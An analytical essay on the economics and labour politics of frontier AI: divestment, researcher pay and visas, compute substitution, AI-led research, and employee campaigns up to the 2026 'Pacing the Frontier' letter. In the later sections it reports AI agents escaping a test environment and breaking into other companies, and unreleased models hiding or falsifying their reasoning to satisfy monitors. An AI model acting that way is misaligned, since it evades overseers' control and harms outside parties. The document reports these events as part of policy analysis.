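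With dirty companies at 27 per cent of the market, the cost of capital rises by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. A company raising $1 billion would have to earn about $44,000 a year more. If a third of investors refused to hold dirty companies' shares, the rise would be only about 11 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that more than 80 per cent of investors would have to refuse to have a significant effect. They also studied companies that joined or left an index of socially responsible shares. Share prices rose by about 0.24 per cent when companies joined, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

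AI companies may be harder to replace in a portfolio than the companies in this calculation. If they made up 10 per cent of the market, their correlation with other shares was only 0.5 and 2 per cent of investors boycotted them, the formula would give about 0.9 basis points. If AI shares were also twice as volatile as the market, the figure would be four times as large, still under 4 basis points. The moral backlash that Miller predicted could therefore make AI more expensive to fund only if most investors shared it.

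Berk and van Binsbergen recommend buying a company's shares and using the votes to change its policy. That works poorly at Anthropic, where the founders have a majority of the votes on most questions no matter how many shares the public buys. This arrangement protects the company both from investors who want faster profits and from investors who want it to slow down.

### When refusing to invest could matter

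Refusing to buy a company's new shares is different from selling existing ones, because the company receives and spends the money from new shares. Refusing still has little effect if other investors are waiting to buy them. The calculation for public funders applies here too. If worried investors would have supplied 70 per cent of a first round and others would replace only a fifth of that, the company would lose 56 per cent of the round when they refused. It might have to start with far less compute, or might not start at all.

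Such conditions are most likely before a method has worked, when few investors understand it and the company has no revenue. DeepMind in its first years is the best candidate of the four, because hardly any investors took human-level AI seriously. Anthropic's first round is less clear. The named investors were four individuals and a foundation, with no venture firm, but the founders may have preferred people who shared their concerns.

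By 2026 new investors had largely lost the chance to slow the leading companies by refusing to fund them. At the end of June Anthropic still had about $131 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised, so even a complete refusal would have taken time to affect its research. But it had also committed to buying hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power, which made it dependent on a few very large firms. Amazon and Google own much of the company and also supply its compute. If either refused to do business with it, Anthropic would have to replace data centres as well as money, and few other companies have enough data centres to spare.

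## Competition for AI researchers: pay, new companies and visas

A lab can raise billions of dollars in a few months, but training an experienced AI researcher takes longer. Many engineers can build products with existing AI systems, but far fewer have helped to train a frontier system, where a badly chosen experiment can waste weeks on thousands of chips. If a shortage of these people limits the pace of AI development, a lab that hires many of them should speed up and the labs that lose them should slow down. Meta's recruitment drive in 2025 is a rough test of this.

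### What Meta bought in 2025

By the spring of 2025 Meta had plenty of money and chips but a disappointing new model, Llama 4. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people had offers of that size. Meta reportedly offered Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on AI models, a package worth more than $200 million over several years, and Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, one worth about $250 million over four years.

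Meta had recruited more than 50 researchers and engineers by August, when it paused hiring. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, became the group's chief scientist. But some people turned Meta down, and some recruits soon left, including two who returned to OpenAI after less than a month. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, and in November Yann LeCun, who had founded its AI research laboratory in 2013, announced that he was leaving to start a company.

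The packages look less extravagant beside Meta's capital spending. Fifty packages of $200 million each, spread over four years, would come to $2.5 billion a year, about 3.5 per cent of the $72 billion that Meta spent on data centres and other capital in 2025. If the fifty researchers got 5 per cent more out of that equipment, the gain would be worth more than their pay.

The results in 2026 were modest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists six companies in the top tier of the Arena leaderboard that March, and Meta was not among them. Arena rates chatbots by having people choose between two chatbots' answers. Anthropic led with 1,503 points, followed by xAI, Google and OpenAI, all within 22 points, and then by Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Meta's new group had not yet released anything, and its first model, Muse Spark, came out in April. In August, The Daily AI Digest, a newsletter,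 still said Meta had reportedly struggled to keep up with its rivals' most advanced models.

The companies Meta hired from stayed ahead of it, which suggests that a few dozen departures did them little lasting damage. Meta might still have done worse without its recruits, and a year is a short time to rebuild a research group. Most of the recruits had already been working on advanced AI, so the hiring drive mainly moved skilled people between companies. It could have slowed progress at the frontier by disrupting OpenAI's projects, or sped it up by giving good researchers more chips. It also left Meta better placed to compete later. There is no way to separate these effects using the public results, and none of them looks large.

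The Arena ratings also suggest that know-how spreads quickly. A lead of 22 points means voters prefer the leader's answer only about 53 per cent of the time. If building such systems depended on a few irreplaceable people, the companies without them would probably be further behind.

### When more money means higher pay

Meta's offers also raised pay for people who didn't change jobs. In August 2025 OpenAI reportedly gave special bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, roughly a third of its staff. The bonuses increased its research spending without adding researchers.

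In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee found the same effect in American government spending. He pointed out that most research spending is salaries and that the number of scientists responds little to pay, at least for some years, so much of any extra spending goes on paying the same people more. In survey data on wages, he found the largest rises among scientists close to defence work, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. Mining and civil engineers, who had little to do with defence, got no such rise, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research a government gets for its money may be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

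The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage increase in the number of researchers that follows a 1 per cent rise in pay. If this elasticity is e, the share of a small increase in the wage bill that buys additional researchers is:

e ÷ (1 + e)

If the number of researchers is fixed, e is zero and all the extra money goes to higher pay. If e is 0.5, a lab that spends 12 per cent more on salaries raises pay by about 8 per cent and gets about 4 per cent more researchers.

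AI differs from the research Goolsbee studied because labs spend so much on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models. If a lab increases its spending on everything by 12 per cent, the price of chips stays the same and e is again 0.5, higher pay absorbs only about 22 per cent of the extra money, compared with 67 per cent if salaries were the only cost.

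The number of researchers can grow quickly. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates that the staff of frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025. People came from universities and other technology companies, and many learned the work on the job. Goolsbee's finding therefore applies best to the small group who already have frontier experience, because a bidding war for them mostly raises their pay.

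If investors withdrew money from AI, part of the cut would likewise come out of researchers' pay, and some would keep working for less. Research would therefore shrink proportionally less than funding, unless other industries offered the same people better jobs.

Higher pay also harms employers who cannot match it. Goolsbee gives the example of computer makers that received no federal money but had to pay their engineers more because the government was hiring. Universities, non-profit safety groups and small start-ups are in a similar position today, although the new research labs that investors have funded since 2024 can offer founders large shareholdings instead. Frontier labs that bid against one another may therefore draw people out of independent safety research without speeding up their own work much.

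### What one departure costs

A replacement who is 90 per cent as productive costs the lab only a tenth of one researcher's output, but the lab loses more if the post stays empty for a while. Let v be the fraction of a period for which the post is empty, and q the replacement's productivity relative to the person who left. The loss, measured in researchers, is:

v + (1 − v) × (1 − q)

If the lab takes six months to fill the post and the period is two years, v is 0.25. With q at 0.9, the loss is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 0.325 of a researcher. The vacancy accounts for more than three quarters of the loss.

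If 50 people left a lab with 1,000 researchers, on the same assumptions it would lose the equivalent of about 16 people, or 1.6 per cent of its research staff. If having 1 per cent fewer researchers slows progress by 0.5 per cent, the lab would become about 0.8 per cent slower, a delay of four to five days over 18 months.

The answer is very different if the people who leave are exceptional. If someone contributes as much as ten average researchers and their replacement is only half as good, the lab loses the equivalent of 6.25 average researchers with the same six-month gap. Meta's offers suggest that companies believe such people exist, but they don't prove it, because Meta was also paying to get started quickly and to weaken its competitors.

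When a researcher leaves a lab, the industry's loss can differ from the lab's. If the lab hires an equally good replacement from a rival, the rival then has a post to fill, so the industry loses more than the first lab does. But if the researcher who left continues capability research elsewhere, as when someone moves from OpenAI to Meta, the field loses little more than the time spent changing jobs. It loses more when someone resigns on principle and leaves the field. If many leave together, the pool of good replacements also shrinks, so posts stay empty for longer and the new people are less experienced.

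### Training in China, working in America

Governments can affect the supply of researchers more broadly than any one employer can, because so many researchers work outside the country where they grew up. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers who had papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. It found that 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States, but 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China. In 2019, 59 per cent had worked in the United States and only 11 per cent in China. These figures cover published research, so they may not describe the staff of frontier labs, which publish less and less. But all 11 researchers Mark Zuckerberg named when he announced Meta's new group had moved to the United States from abroad, and seven were born in China.

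The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China's growing share of researchers therefore comes mainly from people who never left. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers credited on DeepSeek's main papers had trained and worked only in China.

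The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports. Such restrictions make it harder for American companies to recruit these researchers and for the researchers to exchange ideas abroad. The restrictions probably do little to reduce AI research worldwide, because the researchers keep working in China.

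### The $100,000 visa fee

The United States has made it more expensive to hire researchers from abroad. The H-1B visa lets companies employ skilled foreigners, typically for up to six years, and about 85,000 people a year receive one under the annual limit. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on petitions for new workers outside the country. Employers had previously paid $1,700 to $4,500, according to TechTarget's *U.S. court block of H-1B visa fee adds to uncertainty*.

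On 8 June 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the $100,000 H-1B visa fee was an unlawful tax, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Trump administration appeals ruling against $100K H-1B visa fee*. Four days later he suspended his ruling while the government appealed. In July the appeals court refused to keep the fee in place, according to Financial Express' *Relief for H-1B applicants*. Trump still extended it for another year on 18 September. Lawyers writing in Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* (2026) expected the government to argue that the court's order did not cover the new proclamation, and they expected another lawsuit.

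The $100,000 H-1B fee is a small obstacle for a frontier lab. Spread over six years, it comes to less than $17,000 a year, which is little compared with a salary of several hundred thousand dollars. It does not apply to people who switch from another visa while in the country, which spares many foreign students hired straight from American universities. Leading researchers may also qualify for the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, which has no annual limit. Caldwell (2026), in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year*, reported that more than 700 petitions had included the payment, so the fee priced out many employers but not all.

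The wider visa changes may even help frontier labs. The government now gives applicants for better-paid jobs a higher chance in the visa lottery. The White House says that registrations from the largest technology staffing firms have fallen by 92 per cent since this system and the fee took effect, and that more applications are for people with advanced degrees. With fewer low-paid applicants, more visas are left for highly paid AI researchers.

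Universities, start-ups and non-profits are less able to afford the $100,000 H-1B fee, which may be most of a junior researcher's annual salary. A second proposal, which the Department of Homeland Security published in August 2026, would charge $103,265 for every petition under the annual limit, including those for people already in the country. Universities and non-profit research organisations would be exempt, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Significant Fee Increase For H-1B Cap Petitions* (2026). The exemption would partly protect independent safety research but leave start-ups with the heaviest burden.

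Older studies suggest that companies respond to visa limits by moving much of the work abroad. Britta Glennon of the University of Pennsylvania found that multinational companies expanded their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China, after Congress let the annual visa limit fall from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. Multinationals as a whole hired three or four people abroad for every ten visas they lost, and the most international companies hired about nine. Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen compared companies that won and lost the visa lotteries for 2006 and 2007 and found that winning had no clear effect on how many patents a company obtained.

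Neither study looked at frontier AI. That work may be easier to move than most, because a researcher in London or Toronto can run experiments on the same American chips, but it may also depend more on a few people talking every day in the same building. TechTarget reports that some companies responded to the fee by freezing H-1B hiring, and that advisers suggested setting up offices abroad. The evidence suggests that visa restrictions affect where research happens more than how much gets done, and that they hurt small employers most. Restrictions might also push researchers into Chinese labs, which would speed up American labs' competitors.

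### Can chips replace researchers?

A lab that cannot find enough researchers might run more experiments instead, or it might find that more chips are useless without people to design the experiments and interpret the results. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. It is the percentage by which a lab increases its ratio of compute to researchers when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a lab can largely make up for a shortage of one with the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one increasingly holds back the work.

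Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024, and fitted this equation:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

K is the compute a company uses for research, H is its number of staff, w is their average wage, r is the price of renting compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Each company has its own constant to allow for lasting differences between companies. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes.

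They then allowed for the growing size of frontier systems. A trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so a lab may need experiments close to the size of its best model. In this version, compute matters only through the number of such experiments it allows. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make people and experiments almost perfect complements.

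The same history can support both answers because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. If they wanted raw compute, they were shifting their spending toward it as it got cheaper, as they would if it could substitute for researchers. If they wanted frontier experiments, their spending grew because each experiment became more expensive and they couldn't do without them.

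Suppose a lab loses half its researchers while its compute stays the same, and that people and compute start out equally important. If the elasticity is 2.58, the lab's research effort falls by about 27 per cent. If it is zero, research effort falls by 50 per cent. Doubling the number of researchers instead would raise research effort by about 47 per cent in the first case but not at all in the second, because the new people would have no compute for experiments unless the lab also got more chips.

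The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not affect either estimate, but if the true ratio changed over the years, the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58, which implies substitutes, to 0.89, just within the range for complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently.

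### AI systems that do the research

A third option for labs is to let AI systems do some of the researchers' work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI system, Claude, had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. At the second-highest level, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at this level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work Anthropic measured was at the top level, where no human is involved.

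Anthropic worked this out from its Slack messages and other internal records, which it rated using its own models. Nobody outside the company has repeated the analysis. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in a February 2026 risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

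The 26 per cent, if accurate, measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster research has become. Suppose that share would once have taken 26 per cent of the researchers' time, now takes none, and everything else takes as long as before. The work then takes 74 per cent of the original time, so it is about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher because AI also helps with the other tasks, or lower because people still have to supervise. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of it. In August the company said its research was significantly faster with AI but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

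If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, progress might eventually accelerate without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration and estimate how strong the feedback would have to be. They measure capability with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. From past data, they estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points, and that efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort. For the process to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must double research effort, which means each point must increase it by roughly 15 per cent.

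Studies from early 2025 found no clear benefit to productivity, but in 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. The index rose by 16 points in between, so the best available figure is a gain of about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of more than ninefold over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because the engineers were judging their own work. They also think the feedback is getting stronger, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

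Below the threshold, the feedback multiplies what people and chips contribute without making them unnecessary. At 9 per cent a point, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 0.56 per cent, then another 0.31 per cent, and so on, for a total approaching 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 per cent. The feedback also multiplies losses. If a lab permanently loses some of its human research effort, its AI systems improve more slowly and so help less with developing the next ones.

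How much human effort a lab needs depends on whether AI can do every part of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that complement one another, some of which only people can do. Making AI more efficient lets a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, but this helps less and less once the human tasks limit progress. Making AI more capable reduces the number of tasks that only people can do. So a lab with 30,000 AI agents, as Anthropic had on its main internal platform in August, may still depend on the few people who choose its research directions and check its results.

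AI already makes the departure of an ordinary researcher less disruptive. In the earlier example, a lab that took six months to replace someone lost 0.325 of a researcher over two years. If AI systems did half of that person's work while the post was empty, the loss would be 0.2. Losing the people who direct the AI systems may become more disruptive for a time. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. Each person would direct about 1 per cent of the work, so ten people who left together could disrupt a tenth of it until the company replaced them. If AI systems learned to direct the work as well, staff would lose that power to disrupt it, and the pace would depend mainly on who controlled the chips.

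## AI company staff as a collective force: Google, OpenAI and the 2026 letter

A lab can replace one ordinary researcher fairly easily, but not most of its staff at once, so employees can put more pressure on a company when they act together. Google's staff acted together in 2018 over military work, and OpenAI's did in 2023 to get their chief executive back. In 2026 staff at several companies asked for a way to slow AI down. Only the 2026 campaign was about the pace of AI, but the earlier disputes give a better idea of what staff can win and how long they can keep it.

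### Google and the Pentagon

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Its share of the work was small, reportedly worth about $9 million at first. In 2018 roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*; other reports say about a dozen resigned. That June, Google's head of cloud computing told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. She reportedly said the backlash had been terrible for Google, which is a good reason to think the protest caused the decision.

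Google also published AI principles that June, including a pledge not to build AI for weapons. In October it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, citing those principles and its lack of some government certifications.

The Pentagon continued Maven without Google, using other contractors, mainly the data-analysis company Palantir. By 2025 it had raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. The protest may have delayed the programme by some months, but it had little effect on the pace of frontier AI because Maven used existing image-recognition methods.

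In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles. A year later, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "any lawful" use of their systems on its classified networks. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

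Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, spent several months trying to stop Google from doing the same. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he explains that he expected the company to accept losing 100 ordinary engineers, but not a few people it could hardly replace. So he focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and co-lead of its Gemini models, who in 2018 had signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to intervene. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but nothing public suggests he threatened to leave.

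Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for the contract. It would have created a review body that Google could overrule only if it told its AI staff that it had done so. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, sent Turner to two senior policy staff, who never gave him a verdict. Google later told Business Insider that it had been receptive to his ideas, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*.

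The earlier protest still had some effect. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had pulled out in 2018 and might do so again. The brief that Dean and others had signed added to their doubts. But Google made the deal in April, despite a letter from more than 600 employees asking it to refuse classified work. The contract states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording is not binding, and that Google must adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

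Turner left on 9 June. Dean left in August, though he has not publicly linked his departure to the contract. In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned over Google's military work for the United States and Israel (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). None of these departures has undone the agreement.

Staff had less power than in 2018 for several reasons. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had made people more cautious, and that after Maven Google shut down its internal social network and many of the internal mailing lists that had made organising easier. Google was also one of eight firms in the agreements that the Pentagon announced on 1 May, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), so managers could argue that a refusal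 would only send the work to a rival. They had also seen from Anthropic's treatment that a refusal might harm the company.

OpenAI's staff did slightly better that spring. The company's deal with the Pentagon provoked internal dissent, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Staff and customers complained at the same time, so it is hard to tell which group influenced him.

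### OpenAI's staff against its board

On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the power to dismiss him and a legal duty to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors. They gave the staff almost no explanation. Within three days Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest.

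On 20 November 2023, OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to follow Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to Microsoft unless the whole board reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. About 500 people had signed by that morning, and about 740 of roughly 770 employees eventually did. They included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman. Late the next day, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of those four directors, including Sutskever, lost their seats.

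Many employees admired Altman and could not see what he had done wrong. They also had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were about to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went through after he returned. Some employees later told reporters that they had felt pressure to sign and had not really wanted to work for Microsoft. Nobody knows how many would have left, but the directors could hardly risk losing them.

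People still disagree about whether the board was right. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that investigated concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of a dispute about safety or the pace of development. It also found that his conduct had not required dismissal. The staff overturned a decision by the only body with the authority to overrule the chief executive. The trustees who elect some of Anthropic's directors could meet the same resistance if they tried to stop a project that most employees wanted to finish, especially now that employees own shares whose price depends on the project.

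Carrying out the threat would also have done little to slow AI. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to much of its technology, so the staff could have resumed similar work there after some months of disruption. According to the staff's letter, the directors had told managers that destroying the company could be "consistent with the mission", which makes sense only if destroying the company would also have stopped the work.

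### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. A week later, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. Because competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately ...".

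The signatories of the 2026 letter wanted governments to have the means to slow AI if that became necessary, such as a way to check that rivals in another country were slowing down too. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out, so employees who thought it was too early for a slowdown could sign alongside others who wanted one immediately. News reports nevertheless often described the letter as a call for a slowdown, as ABC11 did in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

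The copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous. Many of the others were senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply to reporters.

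In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the letter struck about the best possible balance between making a strong statement and getting important people to sign it. He also quotes a harsher reading by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about advanced AI for two decades. Soares objected that the opening line, which says only that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", hides a dispute among experts over whether the risk of destroying civilisation is a few per cent or more than 90. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately. He also doubted that better security and oversight would help against machines that could improve themselves.

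In September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July statement, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* reported. Anthropic's alignment lead, who works on making AI do what people intend, responded that he put the chance of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade above 10 per cent. Within days, staff at both companies, including members of OpenAI's safety team, publicly supported a slowdown, according to The News International's *Why AI's own builders are suddenly begging you to slow down* (2026). By then the July statement had about 1,400 signatures.

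More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills in late November for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). They described unreleased models that were hard or impossible to control in tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared executives would put profit first.

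Keeping a model inside the company would meet the demand not to release it, but would do little to slow AI development. The company could still use the model for its own research, and outsiders would have less chance to study it. Anthropic similarly said in its reply to Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Halting training would slow frontier development directly, but fewer employees seem to have asked for that.

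### Did the staff change what the companies did?

OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The break-in came before the employees' statement, so the statement cannot have been the reason. The break-in also frightened both executives and staff, which probably explains part of what each did afterwards. If an accident alarms everyone in a company, managers may slow down soon after a staff protest even if the protest made no difference.

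Anthropic's case is less clear. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. According to Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, he said that no incident prompted the decision. The press report about worried employees, published six days earlier, probably did not cause the decision either, because a spokesperson had already mentioned a training delay in that report. Arguments inside the company before then could have caused it. Amodei had signed the July statement, and there is no public record of whether his staff persuaded him, he persuaded them, or both were reacting to the same test results.

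Outsiders were also pressing the labs to slow down. In the summer, US export controls led to the suspension of two Anthropic models for several weeks, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models, according to Fortune (2026). In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier labs to agree on a common pace, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). With so many pressures at once, the strongest claim the evidence supports is that the staff's warnings made it easier for executives to slow down without seeming eccentric.

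The employees addressed their July request to the US government, but President Trump dismissed the need for any slowdown, arguing that it would make American labs lose to China. The November report had a clearer effect on Congress, though only on what members said. Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the worried employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the next year to act, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

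### Leave or stay?

Employees who think their company is doing something dangerous disagree about whether to resign. Resigning deprives the company of their labour and warns everyone else, but it may put less cautious colleagues in charge. Those who stay keep some influence but contribute to the work they think is dangerous.

In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner argues that staying to influence the company from inside has been given a fair chance and has failed. When Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, he obtained a promise that nobody would use its technology for military purposes. Google later refused his request for a partly independent DeepMind board, and he decided to rely instead on personal trust and being included in decisions. Yet the 2026 contract contained no binding concession to employees with ethical objections. Turner asks when insiders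 would ever get one if they could not get it on so clear a question. Turner adds that a pledge loses its value if the people who signed it stay after the company crosses the line, because nobody will believe their next threat.

Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Turner's own campaign is also some evidence for staying, at least for a time. As an employee he could organise a petition among colleagues, have lunch with the chief scientist and message the chief executive, but he gave up that access when he left. A threat to resign works only while the person still has the job, so the best time to make it is just before a decision. Dean's departure in August came more than three months after Google signed, too late to affect the terms.

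Whether quitting helps slow risky AI development depends on the job. A capability researcher's departure may slow frontier development, but a safety researcher's departure takes away some of the work that makes delay worthwhile. Several of the best-known people to leave were safety researchers, including Turner, Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research until February 2026. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and Turner became an independent researcher, so both stayed in the field, but the companies they left had fewer people with a professional reason to object.

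Replacing the staff who resign can make this worse. Suppose 100 of a lab's 1,000 researchers would support a demand to slow down, and half of them resign. Worried people are less likely to apply for the vacant posts after such a public quarrel, so suppose only one of the 50 replacements shares the concern. The lab still has 1,000 researchers, but only 51 would support the next demand.

However, one resignation can lead colleagues to speak publicly, as Coxon's did. A resignation is the strongest signal when the person gives up something to leave, because that is hard to fake. Coxon reportedly left Anthropic before he had worked there long enough to keep his shares. Repeated resignations may weaken the signal, though. By the time Coxon left, the public had been reading for more than two years about worried researchers leaving AI companies.

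Staff can also stop working without resigning. Liguori tried this alone the day after news of the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. A strike would do the same on a larger scale, and in her interviews with Biddle she discussed unions as a way to dissent. Strikers keep their jobs, so they can bargain over their return. But a strike works best when the employer urgently needs the work, and a dispute over pace might last for years.

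### What makes a staff threat credible

The four largest campaigns differed greatly in how many people took part and what they threatened to do:

| Campaign | Share of staff who signed | Threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven petition, 2018 | About 5% of Google | More resignations and bad publicity | Google did not renew the contract |
| OpenAI staff letter, 2023 | About 96% of OpenAI | A mass move to Microsoft | Altman returned and most of the old board left |
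| Google letter on classified work, 2026 | 0.3%, later about 0.5%, of Google | None | Google signed the contract |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | About 10% of Anthropic, 3% of OpenAI and 2% of Google DeepMind | None | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the request |

The July percentages are approximate, because they are based on LinkedIn employee numbers and count signatories from the rest of Google as DeepMind staff. They also understate the signatories' importance, because leading researchers were more likely to sign than the average employee. A few such people may matter more than hundreds of others, as Turner assumed, but only if they are willing to leave. Employees who sign a statement that their chief executive supports do not learn whether he would listen if they disagreed with him.

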